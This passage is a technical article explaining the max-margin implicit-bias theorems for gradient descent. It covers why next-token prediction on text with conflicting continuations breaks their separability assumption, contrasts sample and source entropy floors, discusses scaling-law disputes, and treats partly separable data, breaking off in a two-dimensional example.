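# Next-Token Prediction on Non-Separable Text and the Limits of Max-Margin Theorems

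## What the max-margin theorems prove and what they assume

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it by next-token prediction on a large body of text. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. The usual measure of that error is cross-entropy, which is also used to train image classifiers and many other systems.

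A family of theorems shows that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights toward the classifier with the largest margin if it runs for long enough. Roughly, this classifier keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes. The main condition is that some setting of the weights gets every training example right. Text often doesn't meet this condition, because different words can follow the same context and a model can't rank more than one of them first.

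### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. The context is the sequence of tokens after which the model predicts the next one. For each token $z$ in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit $s_z$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q(z) = \frac{e^{s_z}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

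Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them does not change the softmax probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so softmax cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero or one while the logits are finite, and much of the theory depends on this.

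Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log q$ over the tokens that came next, where $q$ is the probability the model gave each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats (ln 2), and one given 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. The formula includes only the probability of the token that came next. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the other tokens lose probability indirectly, because softmax probabilities have to sum to one.

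In ordinary classification, each input has one label, so a photograph of a cat is labeled only "cat". Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, stresses that in text, the same context can occur many times in a training set, followed by different tokens. The paper's example is "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" might follow, each with its own frequency.

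For one such context, write $\hat p(z)$ for the share of its occurrences that token $z$ follows. The cross-entropy on that context then splits in two:

$$-\sum_z \hat p(z)\log q(z) \;=\; -\sum_z \hat p(z)\log \hat p(z) \;+\; \sum_z \hat p(z)\log\frac{\hat p(z)}{q(z)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token and depends only on the data. The second is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies. Averaged over all contexts, cross-entropy is still the sum of these two terms. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, so the loss can't fall below the entropy.

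The same identity holds for the finite training set (the sample), using counted frequencies, and for the process that generates the text (the source), using true probabilities. Each therefore has its own entropy floor. The sample's floor is zero exactly when every context in it is one-hot, meaning that only one distinct token follows that context in the sample. The max-margin theorems require at least this condition.

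### Separability, margin and implicit bias

The simplest setting has two classes. Each example is a vector $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and a classifier with weight vector $w$ predicts that the label is the sign of $w \cdot x_i$. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ makes $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ positive for every example. The two-class form of cross-entropy is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u = y_i\, w \cdot x_i$.

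Multiplying $w$ by ten changes none of the predictions, so a fair comparison between classifiers has to fix the length of $w$. For $w$ of length one, the margin is the smallest value of $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ over the training set. Geometrically, it is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example (Sutherland, 2025, lecture notes, *Implicit Regularization and Margins*). The max-margin direction maximizes this distance. The shortest $w$ with $y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1$ for all $i$ points in the same direction, and the problem of finding it has an older name, the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM).

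Separable data usually have infinitely many separating directions. Scaling up the weights along any of them sends the loss toward zero, so the training algorithm, rather than the loss alone, determines which one is found. Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to reach one solution among many that fit the data equally well, without any explicit penalty in the objective. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the case with more input dimensions than examples, where some separating directions do well on new data and others do badly. Classical learning theory gives guarantees for classifiers with a large margin, so a bias toward large margins partly explains why an algorithm generalises.

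### The theorem for linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent drifts in just this way. Take any linearly separable dataset, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail (the logistic loss has one), any starting point and a small enough fixed step size. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

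where $\hat w$ is the SVM solution and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. Either way the first term wins, and the direction of $w(t)$ converges to the max-margin direction.

If some $w_*$ separates the data, the loss has no finite minimum. From any finite $w$, a small step along $w_*$ raises the score of every example on its correct side and so lowers every term of the loss. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite $w$. But gradient descent with a suitable step size on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, so the scores of all examples must go to infinity, and so must the length of the weight vector.

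The loss has an exponential tail, so once scores are large, an example with score $u$ enters the gradient with a coefficient of about $e^{-u}$. If the weights have length $r$ and point in a direction that puts example $i$ at distance $m_i$ from the boundary, that coefficient is about $e^{-r m_i}$. For two examples at distances 1 and 1.5, the farther one's coefficient is less than one per cent of the nearer one's at $r = 10$, and about two billionths of it at $r = 40$. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore supply almost the whole gradient.

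The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all updates so far, and the starting point becomes negligible as that sum grows. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of only the nearest examples, with non-negative coefficients. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions of the SVM problem, and since that problem is convex, any point that satisfies them solves it. This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof avoids the assumption by substituting $\hat w \log t + \rho(t)$ into the update rule and bounding the remainder $\rho(t)$.

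The same argument explains the logarithm. If the score $u$ of the nearest examples grows at a rate of about $e^{-u}$, then $e^{u}$ grows at a constant rate, so $u$ is about $\log t$ and the loss $e^{-u}$ is about $1/t$. The direction error is the bounded remainder divided by the length of the weights, so it shrinks like $1/\log t$. (For a few degenerate datasets the bound is slightly weaker, $\log\log t/\log t$.) The shortfall in the margin also shrinks like $1/\log t$.

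These rates are very far apart. Halving the direction error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from $10^4$ to $10^8$, and halving it again requires $10^{16}$. Vardi's general rule is that the number of iterations is exponential in the inverse of the tolerated error. The loss also has to become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit. But Vardi cites a result by Shamir that far fewer steps give a decent margin on most of the training set, which is enough for good generalisation.

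Soudry and colleagues illustrated the slow phase with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory predicts this rise, because as the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident even about the images it gets wrong, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As a model approaches the max-margin limit, its probabilities approach zero and one. This does no harm if the labels are certain, but it is far from calibration, in which a model's stated probabilities match the true frequencies.

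The version relevant to language models is multiclass, with a separate weight vector for each class, or token. The data are separable if some set of these vectors scores the correct label strictly highest on every example. Soudry and colleagues showed that for almost all such datasets, gradient descent on softmax cross-entropy again makes the weights grow like $\log t$, now in the direction of the solution to a multiclass SVM. That solution has the smallest total squared norm among all weights that score the correct label at least one higher than every other label on every example.

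### The extension to neural networks and its loss threshold

A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, but many networks have a weaker property that can partly substitute for linearity. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by any positive $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$. Fully connected networks with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones to zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies the normalised margin of homogeneous networks, which is the smallest score advantage of a correct label divided by the weight norm to the power $L$.

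Their theorem assumes that the loss has fallen below a threshold at some point in training. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The loss goes to zero at the rate $1/(t(\log t)^{2-2/L})$ and the norm grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, which match the linear rates when $L = 1$. Every limit point of the weights' direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem. This conclusion is weaker than in the linear case, because the margin problem of a deep network is not convex and, as Vardi notes, a KKT point need not even be a local optimum. The theorem therefore does not prove that the margin reaches its maximum.

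For cross-entropy, the threshold is ln 2, about 0.693, and it applies to the loss summed over all training examples, not averaged. A sum below ln 2 guarantees that the network classifies every example correctly, because each example's loss is then also below ln 2, which means its correct label has a probability above one half. With a million examples, the average loss has to be below about 0.0000007 nats.

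If one context occurs twice in the sample with different next tokens, the model gives these tokens probabilities $a$ and $b$ that sum to at most one. Their product is then at most one quarter, so the two occurrences together add at least $\ln 4 = 2\ln 2$, or 1.386 nats, to the loss. Since no other term of the loss is negative, a single such conflict keeps the summed loss at twice the threshold or more, whatever the size or design of the network. Any positive entropy floor in the sample implies at least one such conflict, so with a positive floor the theorem never applies. Lyu and Li argue that some condition of this sort is unavoidable, since without separation there is no positive margin to study.

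Later work has widened the class of networks and kept the condition. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved for two-class problems that the direction of the weights converges to a single limit rather than circling forever between several. They start from the same bound on the summed loss, and their networks can have neither biases nor skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged). Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, allow skip connections by treating networks that are only nearly homogeneous. Their starting condition is stricter, because the threshold shrinks by a further factor that depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) restates the result for a single layer of attention, the component with which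 transformers combine information from different positions in a text. As before, the norm grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time only if the max-margin problem has a solution.

### The assumptions

Put together, the theorems need the following.

- The data are separable by the model in question. When Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, lists max-margin bias among the theoretical ideas that ought to leave visible traces in modern networks, the predicted trace is a normalised margin that keeps growing "once training error hits zero". On text with conflicting continuations that moment never comes.
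- The loss tends to zero. The whole mechanism depends on weights that grow without limit, because only then do the nearest examples drown out the rest. Losses with heavier, polynomial tails can also go to zero, but they lead elsewhere.
- There is no weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on the size of the weights. With a fixed penalty the best weights are finite, and Soudry and colleagues note that they generally do not maximise the margin. *ImpMIA* (2025) gives the condition that takes over: the trained weights are a combination of the gradients of all the examples, each with a coefficient set by the slope of the loss at that example. Distant examples count for less, but they don't drop out. The max-margin direction returns only as the penalty shrinks to zero.
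- Training goes on for a very long time. To make the margin grow visibly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, and after 9,000 epochs their training loss was below $10^{-800}$.
- The algorithm is gradient descent or a close relative. Momentum and random mini-batches seem to leave the limit alone. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, does not: in a small test by Soudry and colleagues it had still not found the usual max-margin direction after two million epochs.

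The text itself can violate the separability assumption when the same context appears with two different continuations. A developer can switch off weight decay or train for longer, but neither change removes this conflict.

### Doctor or lawyer

The smallest case of failure needs one context and a vocabulary of two words. In the sample, "doctor" follows the context three times and "lawyer" once. Let $g$ be the logit of "doctor" minus the logit of "lawyer". The model then gives "doctor" the probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the cross-entropy is

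$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log(1+e^{-g}) + \tfrac{1}{4}\log(1+e^{g})$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $g$ is the probability of "doctor" minus 3/4. Training therefore raises $g$ when that probability is below 3/4 and lowers $g$ when it is above. The derivative is zero at $g = \ln 3$, about 1.10.

| Logit gap | Probability of "doctor" | Cross-entropy (nats) | Excess over the floor (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
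| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| 1.10 (ln 3) | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.799 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.257 | 0.694 |

At the balance point, the KL divergence is zero and the loss equals its entropy floor of 0.562 nats. A model with a logit gap of 3 in favor of "doctor" has a higher loss than one that assigns both tokens equal probability. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) describes cross-entropy training as continually pushing the likelihoods of the leading tokens further apart. That is correct for the setting in that passage, where each context has a single target token, but with a 3-to-1 split, training stops widening the logit gap at ln 3.

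None of the steps in Soudry and colleagues' proof holds here. The loss has a finite minimum, so no weight has to diverge. Both words still contribute gradients at the optimum, but these are equal and opposite. Near the minimum, the remaining error in $g$ shrinks by a constant factor per step, so there is no slow logarithmic phase. The model ranks "doctor" first, which is the best a classifier could do, and still gets one example in four wrong. If the vocabulary also contains a word that never follows the context, such as "run", its logit has to fall without limit relative to the other two, while the gap between "doctor" and "lawyer" still settles at ln 3.

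## In which senses text is non-separable

In the "doctor" and "lawyer" example, text is non-separable because the training set contains one context with two different continuations. People also call text non-separable because language is unpredictable, or because no model is large enough to distinguish every context. These claims about the training set, the language and the model are easily confused. The max-margin theorems depend directly only on the ones about the training set and the model.

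### The sample, the source and the model

A sample is conflicting if it contains the same context with two different next tokens, which gives it a positive entropy floor. A source is random if more than one token has a real chance of following some context, regardless of what the sample contains. A model is too limited if it can't rank the right token first for every context in a sample without conflicts.

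A sample can conflict even without a random source. For example, a text might repeat "red red blue" forever while a model sees only the last word. After "blue" the next word is always "red", but after "red" it is "red" or "blue" equally often. Two thirds of the positions have "red" as their context, so the sample's floor is two thirds of ln 2, or 0.462 nats. Anyone who sees the last two words can predict the text perfectly. The model is also large enough for the contexts it receives, since a table with one logit for each pair of context word and next word can get arbitrarily close to the floor.

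This example depends on the model having less context than the source uses. If both use the same context, a conflict in the sample proves that the source is random there, because a deterministic source could not have produced both continuations. But a random source can also produce a sample without conflicts. Suppose a log of fair coin tosses reads "Toss 1: heads", "Toss 2: tails" and so on. The source's floor is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per toss. Each numbered context occurs only once, however, so the sample's floor is zero, and a model with a separate weight for each toss number can separate the log.

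Text can also be non-separable because of the model's limits, even when each context determines the next token. Let the contexts be "yes yes", "no no", "yes no" and "no yes", and let the next token be "same" if the two words match and "different" if they don't. Suppose a linear classifier receives the words as two numbers, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Whatever its weights, the scores of "yes yes" and "no no" have the same sum as the scores of "yes no" and "no yes", so the first two can't both be positive while the last two are both negative, as separation requires. The classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. If it also receives the product of the two numbers, the same data become separable.

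| Example | Sample's floor (nats) | Source's floor (nats) | Lowest loss the model can approach on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red red blue", one-word context | 0.462 | 0 with two words of context | 0.462 |
| Numbered coin tosses, one weight per toss | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| "same" or "different", linear classifier | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

If the same context recurs with a different continuation, the text has a conflict and no model can separate it. Text without conflicts can still be non-separable for a model with too little capacity, and a later section discusses how much capacity real text requires. A random source does not rule out separability, as the coin log shows. How often conflicts occur in a real corpus therefore matters a great deal.

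### How often contexts repeat

Liu, Min and colleagues (*Infini-gram*, 2024) built an index that can count token strings of any length in a corpus. For one analysis, they indexed 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from many domains, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. For each token in held-out documents, they found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus. The median run was 6 tokens and the mean about 8.

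At more than 90% of the held-out positions, the four preceding tokens also occur together in the corpus. But those four tokens seldom determine the next one. The token that actually followed made up more than half of their continuations in the corpus at only 29% of positions. Using the longest matching run instead of four tokens raised this figure to 47%, and it was above 75% where the run had at least 15 tokens.

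At more than half of the positions, the longest matching run had only one continuation in the whole corpus. In the terms used here, that run is a one-hot context. The held-out text went on with the same token 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, adding the held-out document to the corpus would have turned a one-hot context into a conflict. So a context can be one-hot simply because the sample is finite, even when the sample is hundreds of billions of tokens. (A caveat is that a matching run is only the tail end of the context. Earlier text in the document may explain some of the differences.)

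A language model usually sees far more than eight tokens. If the context reaches back to the start of the document, there is a simple upper bound on the sample's floor. The largest index that Liu and colleagues built covers 5 trillion tokens in about 6 billion documents, with an average length of 857 tokens. Suppose a predictor knows all the frequencies in this sample. By the chain rule of probability, its total loss along one document is the negative logarithm of that document's share of the collection. Averaged over documents, this is at most log₂ of 6 billion, or 32.5 bits, which is the value when no two documents are the same. Spread over the length of a document, this gives

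$$\text{sample's floor} \;\le\; \frac{\log_2 (6\times 10^9)}{857} \;\approx\; 0.038 \text{ bits per token}$$

Almost all of this small amount comes from the opening words. Once a document's opening differs from every other document's, each later context in it is unique and so has a one-hot next-token distribution. Duplicate documents lower the floor because they repeat long contexts with the same continuation.

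The floor is still above zero, because all documents begin from the same empty context but don't all begin with the same word. Cutting a corpus into fixed-length windows has a similar effect, because the model predicts the first tokens of each window from very little context. If a 4,096-token window matches other text for about its first eight tokens, roughly 0.2% of its positions have contexts that could conflict. Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't apply if the sample contains even one conflict, but these conflicts are confined to a few positions out of thousands.

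Thrampoulidis (2024) wrote that a sample in which every context is one-hot is "essentially improbable" in practical language modeling. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the observation that long training contexts are overwhelmingly unique, so most of the supervision is one-hot. Both statements are right, because most contexts can be one-hot without all of them being so. The proportion of one-hot contexts rises as contexts get longer.

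The fall-off also appears within a single book. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) counts repeated blocks of characters in a novel of about 587,000 characters. Longer blocks repeated less often, and the longest repeats were nearly 60 characters, or about ten English words. In a randomly shuffled copy of the novel, repeats stopped at much shorter lengths. This suggests that writers reuse phrases but rarely whole paragraphs.

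### How random the source is

Researchers can't find the source's floor for long contexts by counting, because nearly every context has been seen once or not at all, so they use trained models instead. A model's expected cross-entropy on fresh text can't be lower than the floor, so every measured loss is an estimated upper bound on it. To guess the floor itself, they fit a curve to the losses of increasingly large models and take the value where the curve levels out.

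*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) gives the two most recent estimates, for different texts and context lengths. It measures loss per byte rather than per token, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable.

| Text and context | Extrapolated floor (bits per byte) | Lowest measured loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web text, up to 512 bytes of context | 0.593 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
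| Web text from August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.458, range 0.375 to 0.481 | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |

For the August 2026 text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used 28 groups of models from five families. They fitted a separate curve of loss against model size to each family and required all the curves to level out at the same floor. The range covers floors that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, capped at the lowest loss any model had reached. They treat it as a sensitivity range and name the uncertainty of the floor as the most important limitation of their results. The measured losses are much more certain than the extrapolations, which assume that the curves keep their shape at sizes nobody has trained. The two rows differ in both text and context length, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of either.

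On the August 2026 text, one token of the Pythia models' tokenizer covers about 4.7 bytes. A floor of 0.458 bits per byte is therefore about 2.15 bits per token, the same uncertainty as a choice among four or five equally likely tokens. This is more than fifty times the bound of 0.038 bits per token on the sample's floor for whole-document contexts. The two figures come from different corpora and tokenizers, but that can hardly account for a gap of this size. **A long-context sample can be almost free of conflicts while the source that produced it is still quite random.**

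The source's floor also depends on how much context the predictor sees. More context can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how fast it falls. Write $H_n$ for the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, and $H_\infty$ for its limit. Their hypothesis is that

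$$H_n - H_\infty \;\propto\; n^{-\gamma}$$

They trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of text and recorded the loss at each context length. At short lengths, the loss curves converged as the training set grew, and their slope in that range gave the exponent. It was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Different transformer designs gave consistent exponents on TinyStories, which suggests that the exponent depends more on the text than on the model.

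These exponents are small. Doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining excess over $H_\infty$ for TinyStories and about 17% for WikiText. If the power law holds that far, halving the excess takes about 8 times as much context for TinyStories and about 14 times as much for WikiText. An estimate for 512 bytes of context therefore doesn't apply to a model that reads a whole book.

This limit is the entropy rate of natural language. According to Tanaka-Ishii, whether the rate is strictly positive remains an open question, and some researchers have conjectured that it is zero. The measurements by Cagnetta and colleagues don't settle the question. To put the curves for different context lengths on a common scale, they treat $H_n$ itself as proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$, as if the limit were zero, and this works well over the lengths they tested. Even if the limit is zero, a power law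 is positive at every finite length, and real models have finite contexts.

### The dispute over a zero floor

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. The fitted value of $E$ was 1.69 nats per token. This value is specific to one tokenizer and one mixture of text, and is now only of historical interest. Researchers have since debated whether there should be a positive constant at all.

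In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) takes the constant to be the conditional entropy of the output given the input. Some outputs depend on information that the input lacks, such as the reader's taste in creative writing or a missing fact in question answering, and a larger model or more data cannot supply it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define their floor in the same way, from the true probabilities of the next token, so in both cases the constant is the lowest loss that the source of the text allows.

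Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws for Code* for a loss floor at or near zero. They consider a model with a window of 4,096 tokens. There are so many possible prefixes of 4,095 tokens that a given one is very unlikely to occur twice in any real corpus. A prefix that occurs once has one continuation, with frequency 1, so the conditional entropy is $-1 \cdot \log 1 = 0$. The average entropy of the corpus should therefore go to zero as contexts grow, so a scaling law should allow a limit of zero.

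This is true of the sample, apart from the few positions with short contexts, but we can't infer anything about the source from it. In a corpus of tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, long prefixes are also unique and each has one continuation, so the sample's floor is again almost zero. But no model can predict new text from this source with a loss below ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token.

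Luo and colleagues, by contrast, fitted losses on fresh text. They trained 117 models on public code and measured each one's loss on a separate internal codebase, which they had checked for overlap with the training set. In expectation, these losses cannot fall below the source's floor. The uniqueness of prefixes in the training corpus is therefore no reason to expect them to approach zero.

Their curve fits don't settle the question either. Fitting the 117 losses with the Chinchilla form gives a constant of 0.2193, while a more flexible form called Farseer gives about 0.0000008. Farseer fits somewhat better (an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%), and it was clearly better at predicting three larger runs they had held out. But the lowest loss in those runs was 0.254, which is above both constants, so the data don't reach the region where the two formulas disagree most.

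Another reason not to take Farseer's limit literally is that, in the fitted formula, the effect of the amount of data vanishes as the model grows. Even with $D$ fixed at 2 billion tokens, the smallest training set in the study, the predicted loss goes to 0.0000008 as $N$ goes to infinity. If that were true, a large enough model could learn from 2 billion tokens to predict unseen production code almost without error. It seems much more likely that the formula works well within the measured range and fails far outside it.

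Code has a nonzero floor even when a complete specification determines what the program must do. Majumdar points out that many token sequences satisfy the same specification, with different variable names, formatting or algorithms, so the entropy of the tokens is still positive.

Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one word for two quantities. The sample's floor approaches zero as contexts lengthen, while the source's floor appears to be well above zero at the context lengths in the estimates above. The remaining disagreement is over the source's floor in the limit of unlimited context, and the argument from unique prefixes doesn't bear on that.

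### Why a single pass descends the source's loss

When a developer makes one pass over fresh data, pretraining is not close to the separable problem of the max-margin theorems, even if nearly all long contexts are one-hot. It would be close, with the few conflicts as noise, if training went over the same sample until the loss on it vanished.

Let $w_t$ be the weights just before step $t$, and let $x_t$ and $z_t$ be the context and next token that the model meets at that step. In a single pass over shuffled, independent examples, $w_t$ depends only on earlier examples. The new example is a fresh draw from the source, so the average of its gradient over everything the source might have produced is

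$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w\big(-\log q_{w}(z_t \mid x_t)\big)\big]_{w=w_t} \;=\; \nabla L_{\text{source}}(w_t)$$

where $L_{\text{source}}$ is the cross-entropy on the source. By the identity from the previous section, this loss is the source's floor plus a KL divergence. With small enough steps, training therefore goes downhill on the source's loss on average, even though it never meets most contexts twice. (Tokens in the same document are not independent of each other, but the argument works in the same way with whole documents as the examples.)

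A model can learn probabilities from contexts that each show it a single outcome, because different contexts share weights and training averages over them. Each example on its own pushes the model toward certainty by raising the logit of the token that came next relative to all the others. When the model's probabilities are correct, these pushes cancel on average over the tokens that could have come next, as they did for "doctor" and "lawyer".

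In the coin log, for example, suppose the model uses a single logit gap $g$ between "heads" and "tails" for every toss, and let $q$ be its probability of heads. With step size $\eta$, a toss of heads raises $g$ by $\eta(1-q)$ and a toss of tails lowers it by $\eta q$. At $q = 0.9$, each heads raises $g$ by $0.1\eta$ and each tails lowers it by $0.9\eta$, so $q$ soon moves back toward one half. No weight grows without limit, even though every context in the log is one-hot.

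If the model instead has a separate gap for each toss number, it can separate the log. Each gap starts at zero and gets one update during the pass, of size $\eta/2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the probability of the recorded outcome rises from 0.50 to about 0.51 and then stays there. One pass therefore moves the model only slightly toward the separating solution. The theorems describe what happens when gradient descent repeatedly revisits the same examples.

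The training loss in a single pass has the same limit. If developers record the loss on each batch before the model updates on it, they measure the loss on fresh text. Its expected value can't be lower than the source's floor, so it can't tend to zero unless that floor is zero. This also applies to the study of code by Luo and colleagues. Even their largest check run used only 567 billion tokens from a pool of about 896 billion, so none of their runs needed to repeat the pool. Even if every prefix was unique, the training loss in those runs would not have tended to zero, let alone the loss on the separate codebase.

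Measurements of real models fit this account. A model near the minimum of the source's loss should be well calibrated on new text, whereas a model near a max-margin limit should give probabilities close to zero and one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested ten Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, or roughly one pass. On the August 2026 web text, they grouped predictions by the probability of the top token and compared that probability with how often the token was correct. The average gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. This tests only the top token, and good calibration doesn't prove that a model is near the minimum, since a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated. But the result is hard to reconcile with one-hot contexts pushing the model toward certainty.

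The argument assumes that each training example is new. Once training returns to a text, the weights already depend on it, so the average gradient on that text is no longer the gradient of the source's loss. Separability of the sample can then matter, as discussed in the section on repeated passes below. Even so, one-hot labels can take a long time to dominate. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on 800 artificial examples in which every context had exactly one label. At epoch 30, the largest model's internal representations still grouped the contexts by shared features such as color and shape. By epoch 10,000, they had moved toward the arrangement that theory predicts as the training loss goes to zero, which depends only on the labels.

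## Gradient descent on data that are only partly separable

A large sample of text has a few conflicting contexts among many one-hot ones. A single conflict breaks the separability assumption in Soudry and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem doesn't cover how gradient descent fits the one-hot majority when it goes over the same sample many times. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) worked out what gradient descent does on any dataset for linear classifiers with two labels. One part of the weight vector converges to a finite optimum, and the other part grows forever in a max-margin direction.

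### How a dataset splits

As before, example $i$ has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. Call $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ its score under the weights $w$, so that a positive score means a correct prediction. An example belongs to the separable part of the data if some direction $u$ gives it a positive score without giving any example a negative one:

$$y_i\, u \cdot x_i > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad y_j\, u \cdot x_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

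The greedy construction goes through the examples one at a time and keeps each one that passes this test. The kept examples form the separable part of the data. Each has its own direction $u$, and the sum of these directions gives every kept example a positive score. The sum gives every other example a score of exactly zero, because an example with a positive score would itself have passed the test.

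Any direction that raises the score of one example in the remainder lowers the score of another. Suppose instead that some direction raised one score there and lowered none. It might lower scores in the separable part, but adding a large multiple of the summed direction would repair that without affecting the remainder. The raised example would then have passed the test, which contradicts its being in the remainder. Moving far enough in any direction spanned by the remainder's inputs therefore makes the loss on the remainder grow without limit. Within that span, which Ji and Telgarsky call $S$, the loss has exactly one minimum, at a finite point $\bar v$.

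If the same input occurs with both labels, both copies go into the remainder, because making one label more likely makes the other less likely. Examples whose inputs have only one label can also end up there, as in the "same" or "different" data from the previous section. In that data, any direction that makes the correct label more likely for one example makes it less likely for another. The separable part is therefore empty, $\bar v$ is zero, and every answer gets a probability of one half.

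### The ray and the two rates

Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient descent approaches the ray

$$\bar v + r\,\bar u, \qquad r \to \infty$$

The offset $\bar v$ is the finite minimizer of the loss on the remainder. The direction $\bar u$ has the largest margin on the separable part among all directions orthogonal to $S$. It must be orthogonal because a component inside $S$ that kept growing would eventually raise the loss on the remainder.

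The loss alone doesn't determine this ray. If the weights start at $\bar v$ and grow in any direction that separates the separable part and leaves the remainder's scores unchanged, the total loss approaches its lowest possible value, which is the minimum loss on the remainder. The implicit bias is the choice of $\bar u$ among these directions. Ji and Telgarsky also showed that the lowest-loss weights within a given length limit follow the same ray as the limit increases.

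Their proof compares the weights after $t$ steps with the reference point $\bar v + \bar u \ln(t)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin of the separable part. This point is optimal on the remainder, and its loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most $e^{|\bar v|}/t$. It is also only about $\ln t$ from the starting point, so the loss of gradient descent can't be much higher than the loss at this point. With a constant step size, the excess loss of gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln t)^2/t$.

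The theorem on the weights themselves assumes inputs of length at most one, a start from zero, and step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. Writing $w_S(t)$ for the component of the weights inside $S$, the bounds are

$$|w_S(t) - \bar v|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{(\ln t)^2}{\sqrt t}\right), \qquad \left|\frac{w(t)}{|w(t)|} - \bar u\right|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\ln\ln t}{\ln t}\right)$$

Without their constants, both expressions are about 0.19 after a million steps. After a trillion steps, the one for the offset has fallen to 0.0008, while the one for the direction is still 0.12. The component outside $S$ grows like $\ln t$, as all the weights do on separable data.

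Constant step sizes improve the bound on the offset to $(\ln t)^2/t$, but for mixed data Ji and Telgarsky proved the bound on the direction only for decreasing step sizes. Soudry and colleagues proved a better rate for the direction on fully separable data. Ji and Telgarsky left open whether that rate also holds for mixed data.

### An example in two dimensions

Take two inputs. The input (1, 0) occurs four times, three times with the label plus and once with the label minus. The input (0.5, 0.5) occurs once, with the label plus. For weights $(a, b)$ the average loss is

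$$\tfrac{1}{5}\Big[\,3\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{a}) + \log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)/2}\big)\Big]$$

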